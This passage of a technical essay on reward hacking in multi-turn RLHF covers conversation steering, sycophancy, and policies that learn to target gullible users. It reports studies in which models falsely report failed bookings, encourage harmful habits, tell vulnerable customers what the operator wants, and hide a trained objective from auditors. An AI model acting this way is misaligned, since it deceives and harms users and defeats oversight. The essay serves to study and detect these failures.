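Training with Model A leads the policy to ask about the eggs, while training with Model B leads it to say goodbye. Any offset above 1 point for thank-you messages is enough to reverse the result. The policy doesn't have to plan ahead to learn this, because training reinforces the goodbyes that came before high totals. A developer couldn't tell the two models apart by testing them on ordinary comparisons, because both fit any set of those comparisons equally well.

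The KL-penalized objective behaves in the same way. With a KL penalty on each reply, the best first reply follows

$$\pi^*(y_1 \mid x_1) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x_1)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\big(r(x_1,y_1) + \mathbb{E}[V(x_2) \mid x_1, y_1]\big)\Big),$$

$$V(x) = \beta \log \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here $V(x_2)$ is the value of reaching the prompt $x_2$, and adding $c(x_2)$ to the scores also adds $c(x_2)$ to $V(x_2)$. If the user always responds as in the table, Model B's 3 points multiply the odds of a goodbye by $e^3$, or about 20, when $\beta = 1$. The offset doesn't change the best second reply, because $x_2$ is already fixed when the policy writes that reply.

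### Dividing the reward among the replies

Could a training algorithm avoid the problem by working out which reply earned which part of the reward? Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, split a rollout's lead over the average into three parts. For the reply $y_k$ to the prompt $x_k$,

$$R - \mathbb{E}[R] = \big(R - Q(x_k,y_k)\big) + \big(Q(x_k,y_k) - V(x_k)\big) + \big(V(x_k) - \mathbb{E}[R]\big),$$

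where $Q$ is the expected total reward after this reply and $V$ is the expected total reward from this prompt, before the policy replies. (This $V$ has no KL penalty in it.) The last bracket is a head start from earlier turns, the middle one is the reply's own contribution, and the rest is luck. Li and colleagues remove the head start by returning to the same point in the conversation and sampling several continuations from there. These share $x_k$, so its offset cancels.

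But the continuations then go on to different prompts, and the offsets of those prompts remain in their rewards. The formula includes these offsets in the contribution of the reply that led to each prompt. More accurate credit assignment would therefore teach the policy to steer more effectively. Li and colleagues built their method for tool-using agents rewarded for the final outcome, and did not test it with a preference reward model.

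*UserRL* (2025) tries several ways of dividing a conversation's reward. One of them credits each reply with its own reward plus discounted later rewards, to encourage early moves that help later. In the egg example, a discount factor $\gamma$ gives the question $2.0 + 1.6\gamma$ and the goodbye $1.6 + 4.0\gamma$ under Model B, so the goodbye scores higher whenever $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.17. If $\gamma = 0$ and the replies in a group all answer the same prompt, every offset cancels again. But the policy then gets no credit for a question that makes its next answer better, and giving that credit is a main reason to train on whole conversations.

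### Fixing the offset by convention

A developer can also choose the offset. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) does so for another reason, which is to combine several reward models. The lowest or the median of their scores means nothing if each model has its own offset. The remedy adds a small term to the training loss for each comparison,

$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y_c) + r(x,y_r)\big)^2,$$

which pushes the average score of the two answers toward zero. Typical answers to "Thanks!" and typical answers to a medical question then score about the same. This would remove most of Model B's bonus, although a policy could still gain by reaching prompts on which its own replies are better than typical ones.

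A result from Rafailov and colleagues suggests a stricter convention. Among all the reward models that differ only by an offset, exactly one has the form $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ for some policy $\pi$. Putting this into the KL formula for the value of a prompt gives

$$V(x) = \beta \log \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = \beta \log 1 = 0$$

for every prompt. If the conversation uses the same $\beta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, no prompt is then worth more than another, and steering earns nothing. The policy also has no reason to lead the user toward a solved problem, except as far as the immediate reply already scores well for doing so.

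*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) identifies a related difficulty in extending DPO to whole conversations. A normalizing constant in the reward doesn't cancel between two trajectories of different lengths, so the paper reweights the steps to make it cancel.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

A developer can collect data that determine the offset instead of choosing it, for example by having each answer rated on an absolute scale. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained a reward model to predict the ratings of 13,334 answers. After tuning, it picked the better of two answers to the same prompt 71.8 percent of the time, compared with 74.4 percent for a Bradley-Terry model, so in this case learning the offset came with slightly worse rankings.

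Labelers can also compare answers to different prompts. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that nothing in the Bradley-Terry model requires the two prompts to be the same. If they differ, the probability that the first answer wins is

$$\sigma\big(r(x_1,y_1) + c(x_1) - r(x_2,y_2) - c(x_2)\big),$$

and changing one prompt's offset changes the loss. With enough comparisons linking the prompts, only a single constant for the whole reward model remains undetermined, and that constant is the same wherever a conversation leads. (If conversations vary in length, even this constant matters, because a longer conversation collects it more often.)

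Sun and colleagues proposed such comparisons for a different reason. Two answers from the same model to the same prompt are often about equally good, which makes them hard to label correctly. Sun and colleagues assume that a labeler picks the better answer with probability $\sigma(k\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in quality and $k$ is the labeler's skill. If quality within a prompt follows a normal distribution with variance $1/k^2$, the labeler is right about 67.5 percent of the time. Doubling the variance raises this to 72.5 percent. Comparing answers to different prompts has the same effect if average quality varies as much between prompts as quality does within one.

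The experiments used six base models and two public datasets. A gold reward model with added noise simulated the labeler and made 40,000 comparisons for each setting. Each trained reward model then picked the best of 500 answers to a prompt. Reward models trained on comparisons across prompts picked better answers than those trained on comparisons within prompts. The improvement was largest when the two answers to a prompt were chosen to be similar, and mostly disappeared when they were the best and worst of ten.

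This is good evidence for the labeling method, but it doesn't show whether the offset is right, because all 500 candidates answered the same prompt and any offset cancels when they are compared. The simulated labeler is also a problem if its gold model was trained, as is usual, on comparisons between answers to the same prompt. The gold model's own offsets are then arbitrary, and they carry over into its labels.

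With human labelers, the result would depend on their instructions. When comparing a good explanation of runny yolks with a good reply to "Thanks!", a labeler told to judge how well each reply suits its prompt might call it a tie, while one told to judge how much each user benefited would choose the explanation.

Measuring the offset perfectly doesn't remove the policy's incentive to steer the conversation. Suppose a score correctly reflects how well a reply suits its prompt, and the policy handles thank-you messages perfectly but often makes mistakes on medical questions. The policy will still earn more reward by moving the conversation toward thank-you messages. Measuring the offset removes arbitrary rewards like Model B's 3 points, but to make steering harmless, the score would also have to reflect how much the whole conversation helped the user.

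### Training on heart reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on reactions from real users. Users of Meta's AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to select a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. They do so for about 0.1 percent of replies, often to end a conversation warmly. Users who gave hearts to a higher share of replies on their first day were also more likely to still be active 8 to 14 days later.

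Han and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart. Each example contained up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest message, the reply and the label. Unlike a Bradley-Terry model, this reward model is a classifier. It outputs a probability $p(x,y) = \sigma(s(x,y))$, and its loss for a reply with label $\ell$ (1 for a heart, 0 for none) is

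$$-\ell \log p(x,y) - (1-\ell) \log\big(1 - p(x,y)\big).$$

Adding $c(x)$ to $s$ changes this loss, so the data determine the level of $s$ for each context. If users give more hearts at the end of a conversation, the classifier learns to predict more hearts there. Lambert makes the same distinction between reward models trained on pairs of answers to one prompt and those trained on separately labeled answers.

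Han and colleagues repeated examples with hearts until they made up 10 percent of the training data. If the repetition was even across contexts, it raised the log-odds of a heart by about 4.7 in every context and left the differences between contexts unchanged.

They then trained a 70-billion-parameter chatbot using the classifier and reward models for helpfulness and safety. The policy wrote four replies to each prompt, and training used the highest-scoring one. Three versions of the chatbot differed only in the weight given to the heart score. Users then tried all three in an A/B test, with at least a million prompts per version.

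| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in rate of hearts, relative to no weight | | 9.7% | 28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in helpfulness score | | −4% | −16% |

The 28 percent increase raised the rate from about 0.1 to 0.128 percent of replies. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye for no reason, and answered one user's gibberish with a farewell every time. Even the version with a weight of 0.1 answered a user's greeting by thanking them for the chat and wishing them a wonderful day. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart.

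This looks like Model B's bonus for thank-you messages, but the policy learned it differently. Han and colleagues trained the policy on single replies, so it earned nothing for what the user wrote next, and the case isn't evidence of long-range planning. All four candidates answered the same prompt, so the level for that prompt couldn't affect which of them won. The goodbye raised the score of the reply that contained it. A likely explanation is that the classifier had learned to predict hearts at the end of a conversation, and a farewell makes any exchange look like an ending. The reply itself created the favorable context, much as an invented rule can change how an LLM judge interprets a request.

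The goodbyes also account for little of the increase in hearts. If replies with "bye" get twice as many hearts as other replies, raising their share from 0.72 to 2.8 percent would increase the overall rate by only about 2 percent. Han and colleagues report that the most visible change was a more cheerful tone, which probably explains much more of the increase. Reply length hardly changed.

Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. Training on single replies can thus change the course of a conversation, even though nothing rewards that change. If conversations become shorter, closing replies make up a larger share of the total, and the rate of hearts could rise without any reply becoming more likable. A test on a fixed set of prompts would miss this. Han and colleagues used such a test, with 10,000 prompts, to predict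 how ten earlier chatbot versions would do with users, and its results correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts. But they had not optimized those versions for hearts, so the correlation is weaker evidence about a policy that has learned to close conversations.

One suggested remedy is to reward hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, instead of adding the two scores. A helpfulness model should penalize a goodbye if the user has just said hello, but not if the user is leaving.

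### Four replies to a simulated patient

Steering can pay only if training rewards a reply for what happens later in the conversation. The multi-turn experiment by Baldo and colleagues meets this condition. Each rollout began with a counseling conversation from their dataset. The policy wrote a reply, the language model DeepSeek 4.1 Flash wrote the patient's next message, and this continued for up to four replies by the policy. A Bradley-Terry reward model scored every reply given the conversation up to that point. The reward for the rollout was the mean of these scores, and all of its replies received the same advantage:

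$$A_i = \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} r\big(x_t^{(i)}, y_t^{(i)}\big) - \text{group mean},$$

where $T_i$ is the number of replies. The rollouts in a group shared only their first prompt, so the offsets of the later prompts entered the advantage.

Baldo and colleagues had some hope that this setup would reduce reward hacking. In single-turn training, the reward model scored each reply without access to the policy's earlier ones. Here its input included them, so if earlier replies began with "Okay", it might give a lower score to another that did. But much as in the single-turn run, the reward model's score kept climbing while the counseling benchmark score rose and then fell. With evolving penalties, the benchmark score stayed high.

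The penalties indicate what the policy had learned. The multi-turn run produced 13, some of which matched earlier ones, including those for asking several questions at once and for offering the patient a choice of options. Others were for reciting details the patient had already given, praising ordinary remarks as "powerful", and ending with a stock question about whether there was anything else to discuss. All 13 describe the policy's replies, not changes in what the patient said.

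A few of these habits could influence the patient's next message. One penalty is for questions that offer the patient two interpretations, which, according to its description, steer the patient toward the policy's own interpretations. But the policy also learned to offer options in single-turn training, where influencing the next message earned no reward. The simplest explanation is that the reward model gives such questions a high score immediately.

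The experiment therefore shows that single-turn tricks survive in multi-turn training, but it doesn't show whether the policy steered the patient. Baldo and colleagues did not analyze the patient's messages. They used a language model to propose penalties, and told it to describe only flaws that a judge could recognize in a single reply. A policy that gradually moved its patients toward easy topics might never write a reply that looks bad on its own.

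A policy can also learn to exploit the habits of a simulated user. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained one agent with a simulated user whose messages varied little and another with a more varied version. The agent with the predictable user earned higher rewards in training, but the other agent held up better when a different language model played the user. *LOGIGEN* calls this *user-simulator hacking*. It shows that a policy can adapt to the way its user responds, which steering toward prompts with a high offset also requires. It differs from steering because it can occur even when the reward has no such offset.

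Researchers could test for steering by having a frozen copy of the initial policy write several replies to each prompt that a conversation reaches. Let $b(x)$ be the average score of these replies. Each score in the conversation then splits into two parts:

$$r(x,y) = \big(r(x,y) - b(x)\big) + b(x).$$

If $b(x)$ rises during training for later prompts in the conversations, the policy is reaching prompts where even its old replies would score well. Some of the rise might be legitimate, because a patient who has received good help may be easier to answer. Reading those conversations would help show whether the patients were better off or had only moved to easier topics.

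Training on the first part alone would cancel the offset. In the egg example, suppose that under Model A the frozen policy averages 1.2 after the message about large eggs and 0.7 after "Thanks!". Under Model B, its average after "Thanks!" is then 3.7. Subtracting these averages from the second replies' scores gives the question a total of 2.4 and the goodbye a total of 1.9 under both models. But the policy would then have a reason to reach prompts on which its frozen copy does badly. For instance, it could make the conversation so confusing that only a policy trained on such confusion can reply well.

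## Reading the query for clues about how the answer will be judged

A policy can also raise its reward without changing what counts as a good answer. Different users reward different things, and an evaluator may have one weakness on recipes and another on medical questions. If the prompt contains clues about who will judge the answer or what that judge tends to reward, training can teach the policy to use them.

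### The same query from two users

Ana and Ben each ask a chatbot, "Ten minutes gives a runny yolk, doesn't it?" Each prompt includes notes from that user's earlier chats, which show that Ana acts on the chatbot's advice without checking it and that Ben looks everything up. Ana likes answers that agree with her, but Ben discovers the mistake and marks such answers down. Users like Ana send 2 percent of the prompts. The table gives invented rewards and the share of agreeing answers before training and under the best policy for the KL-penalized objective with $\beta = 0.5$.

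| | Users like Ana (2%) | Users like Ben (98%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for agreeing | 1 | −1 | −0.96 |
| Reward for correcting | 0 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Agreeing answers before training | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| After training with the notes | 45% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| After training without the notes | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

With the notes, Ana's prompt differs from Ben's, so the objective has a separate optimum for each. Agreeing with Ana scores 1 point higher than correcting her, so the odds of agreement grow by a factor of $e^{1/0.5}$, or about 7.4, however rare such users are. Without the notes, the two prompts are identical, and Ben's reward in effect determines the answer to both.

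A real network uses the same weights for everyone. Ben's prompts produce 49 times as many updates as Ana's, and those updates might eliminate agreement altogether before the network learns to tell the two users apart. Only experiments can show whether a network learns to use such a rare clue.

### How preference training rewards agreement

The clue is often a belief stated in the query. *Sycophancy* is the tendency to endorse what the user believes even when it is false. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in the helpfulness comparisons of a public Anthropic dataset. Using only 23 features of each pair of answers, they correctly predicted the labelers' choices 71.3 percent of the time, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most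 predictive features. Truthfulness also helped an answer win, but both people and reward models sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) supports a narrower version of this account. Across three preference datasets, the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average than the rejected ones, and ties were common. The preference for agreement was often largest where agreeing was appropriate, and it varied with the subject and with how the labels were collected. A policy trained on data like these has more reason to learn when agreement is rewarded than to agree with everyone.

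A reward model that ignored the query couldn't favor agreement as such, because "Yes, ten minutes" agrees with Ana and contradicts a user who believes in six. The methods that teach reward models to use the query therefore offer no protection here. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, note that labelers' bias can favor users on both sides of the same issue, and they derive when training amplifies it. For a query that states a false belief, let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if the answer endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. With $\beta$ again as the strength of the KL penalty, training changes the probability of agreement by

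$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(A(x,y),\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]}.$$

In Ana's case, agreeing answers have a weight of 7.4 and correcting ones a weight of 1. The covariance is $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 6.4 \approx 0.575$, and dividing it by the average weight of 1.64 gives the 35-point rise in the table. If the original policy almost never endorsed the false belief, the factor of 0.1 would be close to zero and training would have little to amplify.

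When optimization is weak, only the difference in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers matters. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the labelers, this difference equals their average log-odds of preferring agreement, which can favor one kind of answer even when labelers choose the other more often. Suppose an agreeing answer beats each of nine corrections 60 percent of the time, but beats a tenth, unusually good one only 1 percent of the time. Agreement wins 54 percent of these comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so weak optimization slightly favors correction. Strong optimization can still favor agreement if a few agreeing answers have very high rewards.

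To measure how often real reward models favor agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken guess or an "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. With the same reward model, best-of-$n$ selection made the policy more sycophantic on those prompts as $n$ grew and less sycophantic on the others.

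Labelers may favor agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. In the second case, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the query also rates the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but did not test it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that labelers who work under the same conditions can share a bias, and that checking whether they agree with one another won't remove it.

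Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement. It subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from every answer that endorses a false belief, with

$$\lambda(x) = \max\left\{0,\ \beta \log \frac{m_1(x)}{m_0(x)}\right\},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights $e^{r/\beta}$ of endorsing and correcting answers. For Ana this comes to exactly 1 point, which cancels her bonus and returns the share of agreeing answers to 10 percent. Since a separate penalty for every prompt is impractical, they propose a single $\lambda$ that keeps agreement from rising on average. In the egg example the average has already fallen from 10 to 1.1 percent, so that single penalty would be zero and Ana would get no protection. Either version also needs a program that detects endorsement, and a policy could learn to exploit its errors.

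### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

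The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Like the heart reactions at Meta, the ratings reflected real approval but measured only part of what made an answer good. OpenAI also saw cases in which the chatbot's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

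We can't tell how much the ratings contributed, because several things changed at once and OpenAI calls its assessment early. We also can't tell from the account whether the model treated some users differently from others. But thumbs ratings come from the person who wrote the query, and Shapira and colleagues expect that arrangement to produce the most sycophancy.

### Singling out two percent of users

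*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a policy can learn to treat a small group of users differently. The experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and used language models to play the users. In each round, the policy talked to these users, received thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and trained on those ratings with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from individual answers marked good or bad.

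When every simulated user rewarded bad behavior, the policy learned it within a few rounds. In one setting, users wanted support for a harmful habit, such as drug use, and the policy learned to encourage the habit. In another, users couldn't see that a booking tool had failed, and the policy learned to report that the booking had succeeded.

Williams and colleagues then made 98 percent of the users in the first setting give sensible feedback. The other 2 percent still rewarded encouragement, and their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The policy learned to encourage these users and give the rest appropriate advice. In a demonstration with two users who differed only in character, the same policy supported one in the harmful habit and not the other. The result also held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, so the policy found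 the clue on its own.

The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes from a simulation. A language model playing a gullible person may reward bad advice more consistently than any real person would, which makes the pattern easier to learn. Paid labelers are also harder to target than users, because a policy normally has no information about who will label its answer. It can only learn tricks that work on the average labeler, as in the last row of the egg table.

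Two countermeasures helped less than Williams and colleagues expected. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75 percent of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behavior. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often reduced the behavior, but in the booking setting the policy stopped lying and started talking users out of booking. When the policy wrote out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, so a monitor that relied on the stated reasoning could easily miss the problem.

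### Customers who disclose a weakness

Later work shows that current models can target vulnerable people without any special training. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models as customer-service assistants. In one case, an airline customer short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The assistant recommended the refund in all 20 samples. Once the system prompt told it to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's tight finances as the reason.

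They repeated this with 540 everyday decisions, always choosing a goal that conflicted with the model's own recommendation. Each message came in two versions that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now." A reply counted as exploitative if it used the disclosed situation as a reason or pressure to accept the operator's option, decide immediately or stop asking others.

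Across nine models with downloadable weights, giving the assistant a goal raised the rate of exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for their counterparts. The difference was 6.7 points for anxious customers. Customers who said they understood little were exploited slightly less than those who claimed some knowledge, so the models weren't simply exploiting whoever seemed weakest. Twelve of the 15 models targeted distress or financial strain.

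The exceptions were GPT-6.1-sol, which promoted the operator's option in at most 2.1 percent of replies, and GPT-5.4-mini, which promoted it in 31.3 percent but exploited poorer customers less than richer ones. A capable model can evidently notice that a customer is vulnerable without exploiting them.

These results confirm that models can act on such clues, but the models got their goal from a system prompt, so the results don't show that training on user feedback would produce the same behavior. They do help explain why filtering the training data worked so poorly. On a test where guessing scores 50 percent, language models asked to recognize exploitative replies averaged at most 62 percent accuracy, compared with 79 percent for small classifiers trained for the task.

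### A learned strategy in plain words

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) built an environment much like the case of Ana and Ben. Each prompt contains summaries of a user's earlier chats and a question about a delusional idea, such as the belief that the same black car is waiting at every corner to watch them. Half of the users trust AI uncritically, as one of the summaries shows, and the other half are skeptical. For a trusting user, the reward measures how much the answer agrees with the delusion. For a skeptical user, it measures sensible qualities such as empathy, relevant facts and a more realistic explanation. The true reward uses the sensible criteria for everyone.

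They optimized the system prompt instead of the policy's weights, using a method called GEPA:

1. The policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, answers a batch of training prompts.
2. A stronger language model reads the answers and their rewards and rewrites the system prompt.
3. The new system prompt stays in the running only if it raises the average reward on the same batch.

The best system prompt instructed the policy to look through the user's history for signs of trust. If the user trusted AI blindly, the policy was to play "The Validator" and never cast doubt on their beliefs. If the user checked its advice, it was to play "The Grounding Guide" and kindly explain that no evidence supports the idea. With this prompt, the policy agreed with 92 percent of the trusting users' delusions. The training reward was 0.83 and the true reward was 0.46. The two rewards are the same for skeptical users, so the whole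 difference comes from the trusting half, where the training reward was higher by an average of 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A person can read such a strategy and delete it. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model remove the offending instructions, which raised the true reward and lowered the rate of agreement. In one example, the edited system prompt told the policy to respond to everyone the way it had responded to the skeptics.

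Reinforcement learning on the same rewards produced a similar strategy, but the policy's written reasoning rarely explained why it agreed with some users and corrected others. The measured rate depends on the judge and on what counts as an explanation. For the runs with the most hacking, one judge found some sycophantic intention in 45 percent of the reasoning texts, and Biddulph and Carroll estimate that a stronger judge would find it in about 75 percent.

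The model that wrote the winning system prompt also had instructions to look for reward hacking and access to answers from a policy trained with reinforcement learning. Without such help, only one run in this environment reached a hacking rate above 60 percent. Half of the users here were trusting. If only 2 percent were, fewer than one in five batches of ten prompts would include a trusting user, and the method could easily miss the strategy.

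### Weaknesses tied to kinds of query

The clue can also be the subject of the query, if the evaluator has different weaknesses on different subjects. Anthropic trained a model to exploit such weaknesses so that teams of auditors could practice finding a hidden objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe its training and repeat it with Llama 3.3 70B. (A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it.)

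The model was first trained on synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, even when it doesn't belong, and to Python code with unconventional variable names. They give lower scores to health answers that advise seeing a doctor, and higher scores to sports answers that ask about the user's favorite teams. Methods such as RRM wouldn't remove the chocolate bias, because that bias depends on the query.

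In the replication, the reward was the number of biases that were relevant to the exchange and that the answer followed. An answer earned a point for putting chocolate in an onion soup, but not for including it in a discussion of tax law. Sheshadri and colleagues left five of the biases out of this stage. Training with DPO still made the model exploit those five more often, although it had only read about them. It had apparently learned a more general strategy, roughly to recall which features reward models score highly in this kind of answer and include them. Training the model simply to imitate high-reward answers did not generalize in this way.

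After further training taught the model to hide its objective, automated interrogators almost never got it to confess, even when they already knew the objective. Two indirect questioning techniques that had worked on Anthropic's original model in 1.2 and 11.4 percent of samples failed on the replication. But a sparse autoencoder trained on the ordinary Llama model had one feature that became active when the model exploited many different biases, such as adding needless decimals and recommending movies. The feature also responds to ordinary technical text, so an auditor could use it as a lead but not as reliable evidence that the model is exploiting a bias.

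The researchers gave this model both its knowledge of the evaluator and its reason to use that knowledge, so it doesn't show that ordinary training would produce such an objective. The evidence on how general the objective was is mixed. In one test, a news article in the prompt described a new bias. Training had made Anthropic's original model noticeably more willing to exploit the bias when the article attributed it to reward models than when it attributed it to, say, an academic reviewer. In the replication, this difference was small and within the margin of error.

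### Adapting to a user or exploiting one

A good answer should depend on the user. If Ana is in a hurry, she needs a short one. If she says her ten-minute eggs come out runny, that is evidence, since she may live in the mountains, where water boils at a lower temperature. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a definition by Atwell and others that allows for such evidence. A model is sycophantic if it moves further toward the user's belief than Bayesian reasoning warrants. Suppose a model considers a claim 20 percent likely to be true, and people are twice as likely to make the claim when it is true as when it is false. A user's assertion should then raise the probability to 33 percent, so an answer that treats the claim as 80 percent likely is sycophantic.

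For advice, it helps to ask whether a clue is relevant to what the user needs or only to what the user will approve of. Ana's habit of not checking answers doesn't change how long an egg takes to cook, so a policy that changes the stated cooking time because of that habit is exploiting her. The one legitimate reason to consider her habit is that someone who acts on advice without checking it needs a more careful answer. The policies of Williams and colleagues and of Biddulph and Carroll learned to give such users less careful answers.

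The airline case is easy to judge because the refund is worth more. Suppose instead that the voucher is worth $500, the customer has to buy a ticket home next month anyway, and the airline has told the assistant to promote vouchers. The assistant says that, since money is tight, the customer should take the voucher and save $80. This is adaptation, because the advice is good and the assistant would give it without the airline's instruction. Yet it fits the wording of Jiang and colleagues' definition of exploitation, because it uses a disclosed hardship as a reason to accept the operator's option. Their experiments never test a goal that the model would have recommended anyway, so this conflict doesn't arise in them.

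Now suppose the customer has also mentioned that rent is due on Friday. Cash may then be worth more to them than the extra $80, so a reply that mentions only the saving uses the hardship selectively, though every sentence is true. Comparing that reply with the one the assistant gives without the airline's instruction would show whether the instruction caused the omission. A policy trained on user feedback has no such instruction to remove, so the closest comparison is with the same policy before that training, which may already have been sycophantic.

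### Why average scores miss it

In the egg example, training with the notes lowers the average share of agreeing answers from 10 to 1.1 percent. A developer who tracked only this average would conclude that sycophancy had nearly disappeared, although it had more than quadrupled for users like Ana. The training reward wouldn't reveal the problem either, because correcting everyone earns an average of 0.98 and correcting everyone except users like Ana earns 1.00. Reading random conversations wouldn't help much, since agreeing answers to users like Ana make up only 0.9 percent of the total and a sample of 100 has a 40 percent chance of containing none. A sample of 100 conversations with users like Ana would contain about 45 agreeing answers.

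A benchmark can't detect the behavior if its prompts lack the clue. When Williams and colleagues ran standard sycophancy and toxicity tests on their policies, even those trained entirely on users who rewarded bad behavior often scored about the same as before training, and the policy that targeted 2 percent of users scored no differently. Mixing in safety data improved the scores without removing the harmful behavior, so a developer would have been more confident in a policy that was no safer.

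Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, its offline evaluations were favorable and users in A/B tests seemed to like the new version. A few expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. The sycophancy was broad enough for OpenAI to recognize within days. A failure limited to 2 percent of users could take longer to find and still affect 10 million people, based on the 500 million weekly ChatGPT users that OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported at the time.

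Using pairs of prompts that differ in one clue, as Jiang and colleagues do, avoids the averaging, but someone has to guess which clue to vary. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting the policy's answers to its own training prompts, because those prompts contain whatever clues it learned to use. Normally only the developer has them, so outside auditors would need to be given access.

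## When a standard is beyond the agent's influence

A policy that picks up clues about its user is adapting to a standard, whereas one that invents a rule or steers a conversation toward easy messages changes the standard it will face. Theorists have worked out when an agent can and can't influence its standard. They mostly studied simple agents that learn what to maximize while they act, so their results need some adjustment before they apply to chatbots.

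### Choosing whom to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier career, so the child earns a reward of 10 after the answer "banker" and only 1 after "doctor". The table shows what the child can expect under three assumptions about the parents.

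| What the parents would say | Expected reward, asking the mother | Expected reward, asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both the same, "banker" or "doctor" with equal chances | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each "banker" or "doctor" with equal chances, independently | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

A *reward function* $R$ here gives a reward to each complete history $h$ of actions and observations, and plays the part of the standard. A *learning process* gives the probability $P(R \mid h)$ that $R$ is the right reward function after the history $h$. The process is *unriggable* if the average reward function,

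$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R,$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, both at the start and from every later point. Otherwise it is *riggable*. In the last row, the average is the banker's reward function if the child asks the mother and the doctor's if the child asks the father. The child is choosing a career, not finding out which one is right.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment $\mu$ settle the reward function and the history serves only as evidence about those facts:

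$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

The rule $P(R \mid \mu)$ is fixed, whatever the agent does. In the first row, it assigns the career that both parents favor.

No such rule exists for the second row. In a family where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who asks the mother becomes certain of banking, and one who asks the father becomes certain of medicine. The rule would have to assign both careers to the same family. The child's choice therefore affects the career, although the child gains nothing on average by asking one parent rather than the other.

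Influence of this kind can still do harm. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays in a chess game, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. With or without the swap, the agent has the reward for a white win half the time, so the process is unriggable, and a developer who only counted how often each reward function came up would not detect the swap. But the swap lets the agent earn its reward by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

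With a riggable process, an agent may accept a loss under every candidate reward function. Suppose that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 point in either career. In the last row the child still asks her, because $10 - 1 = 9$ is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabeling of its reward functions leads to this kind of loss.

### Using the answer that a default policy would get

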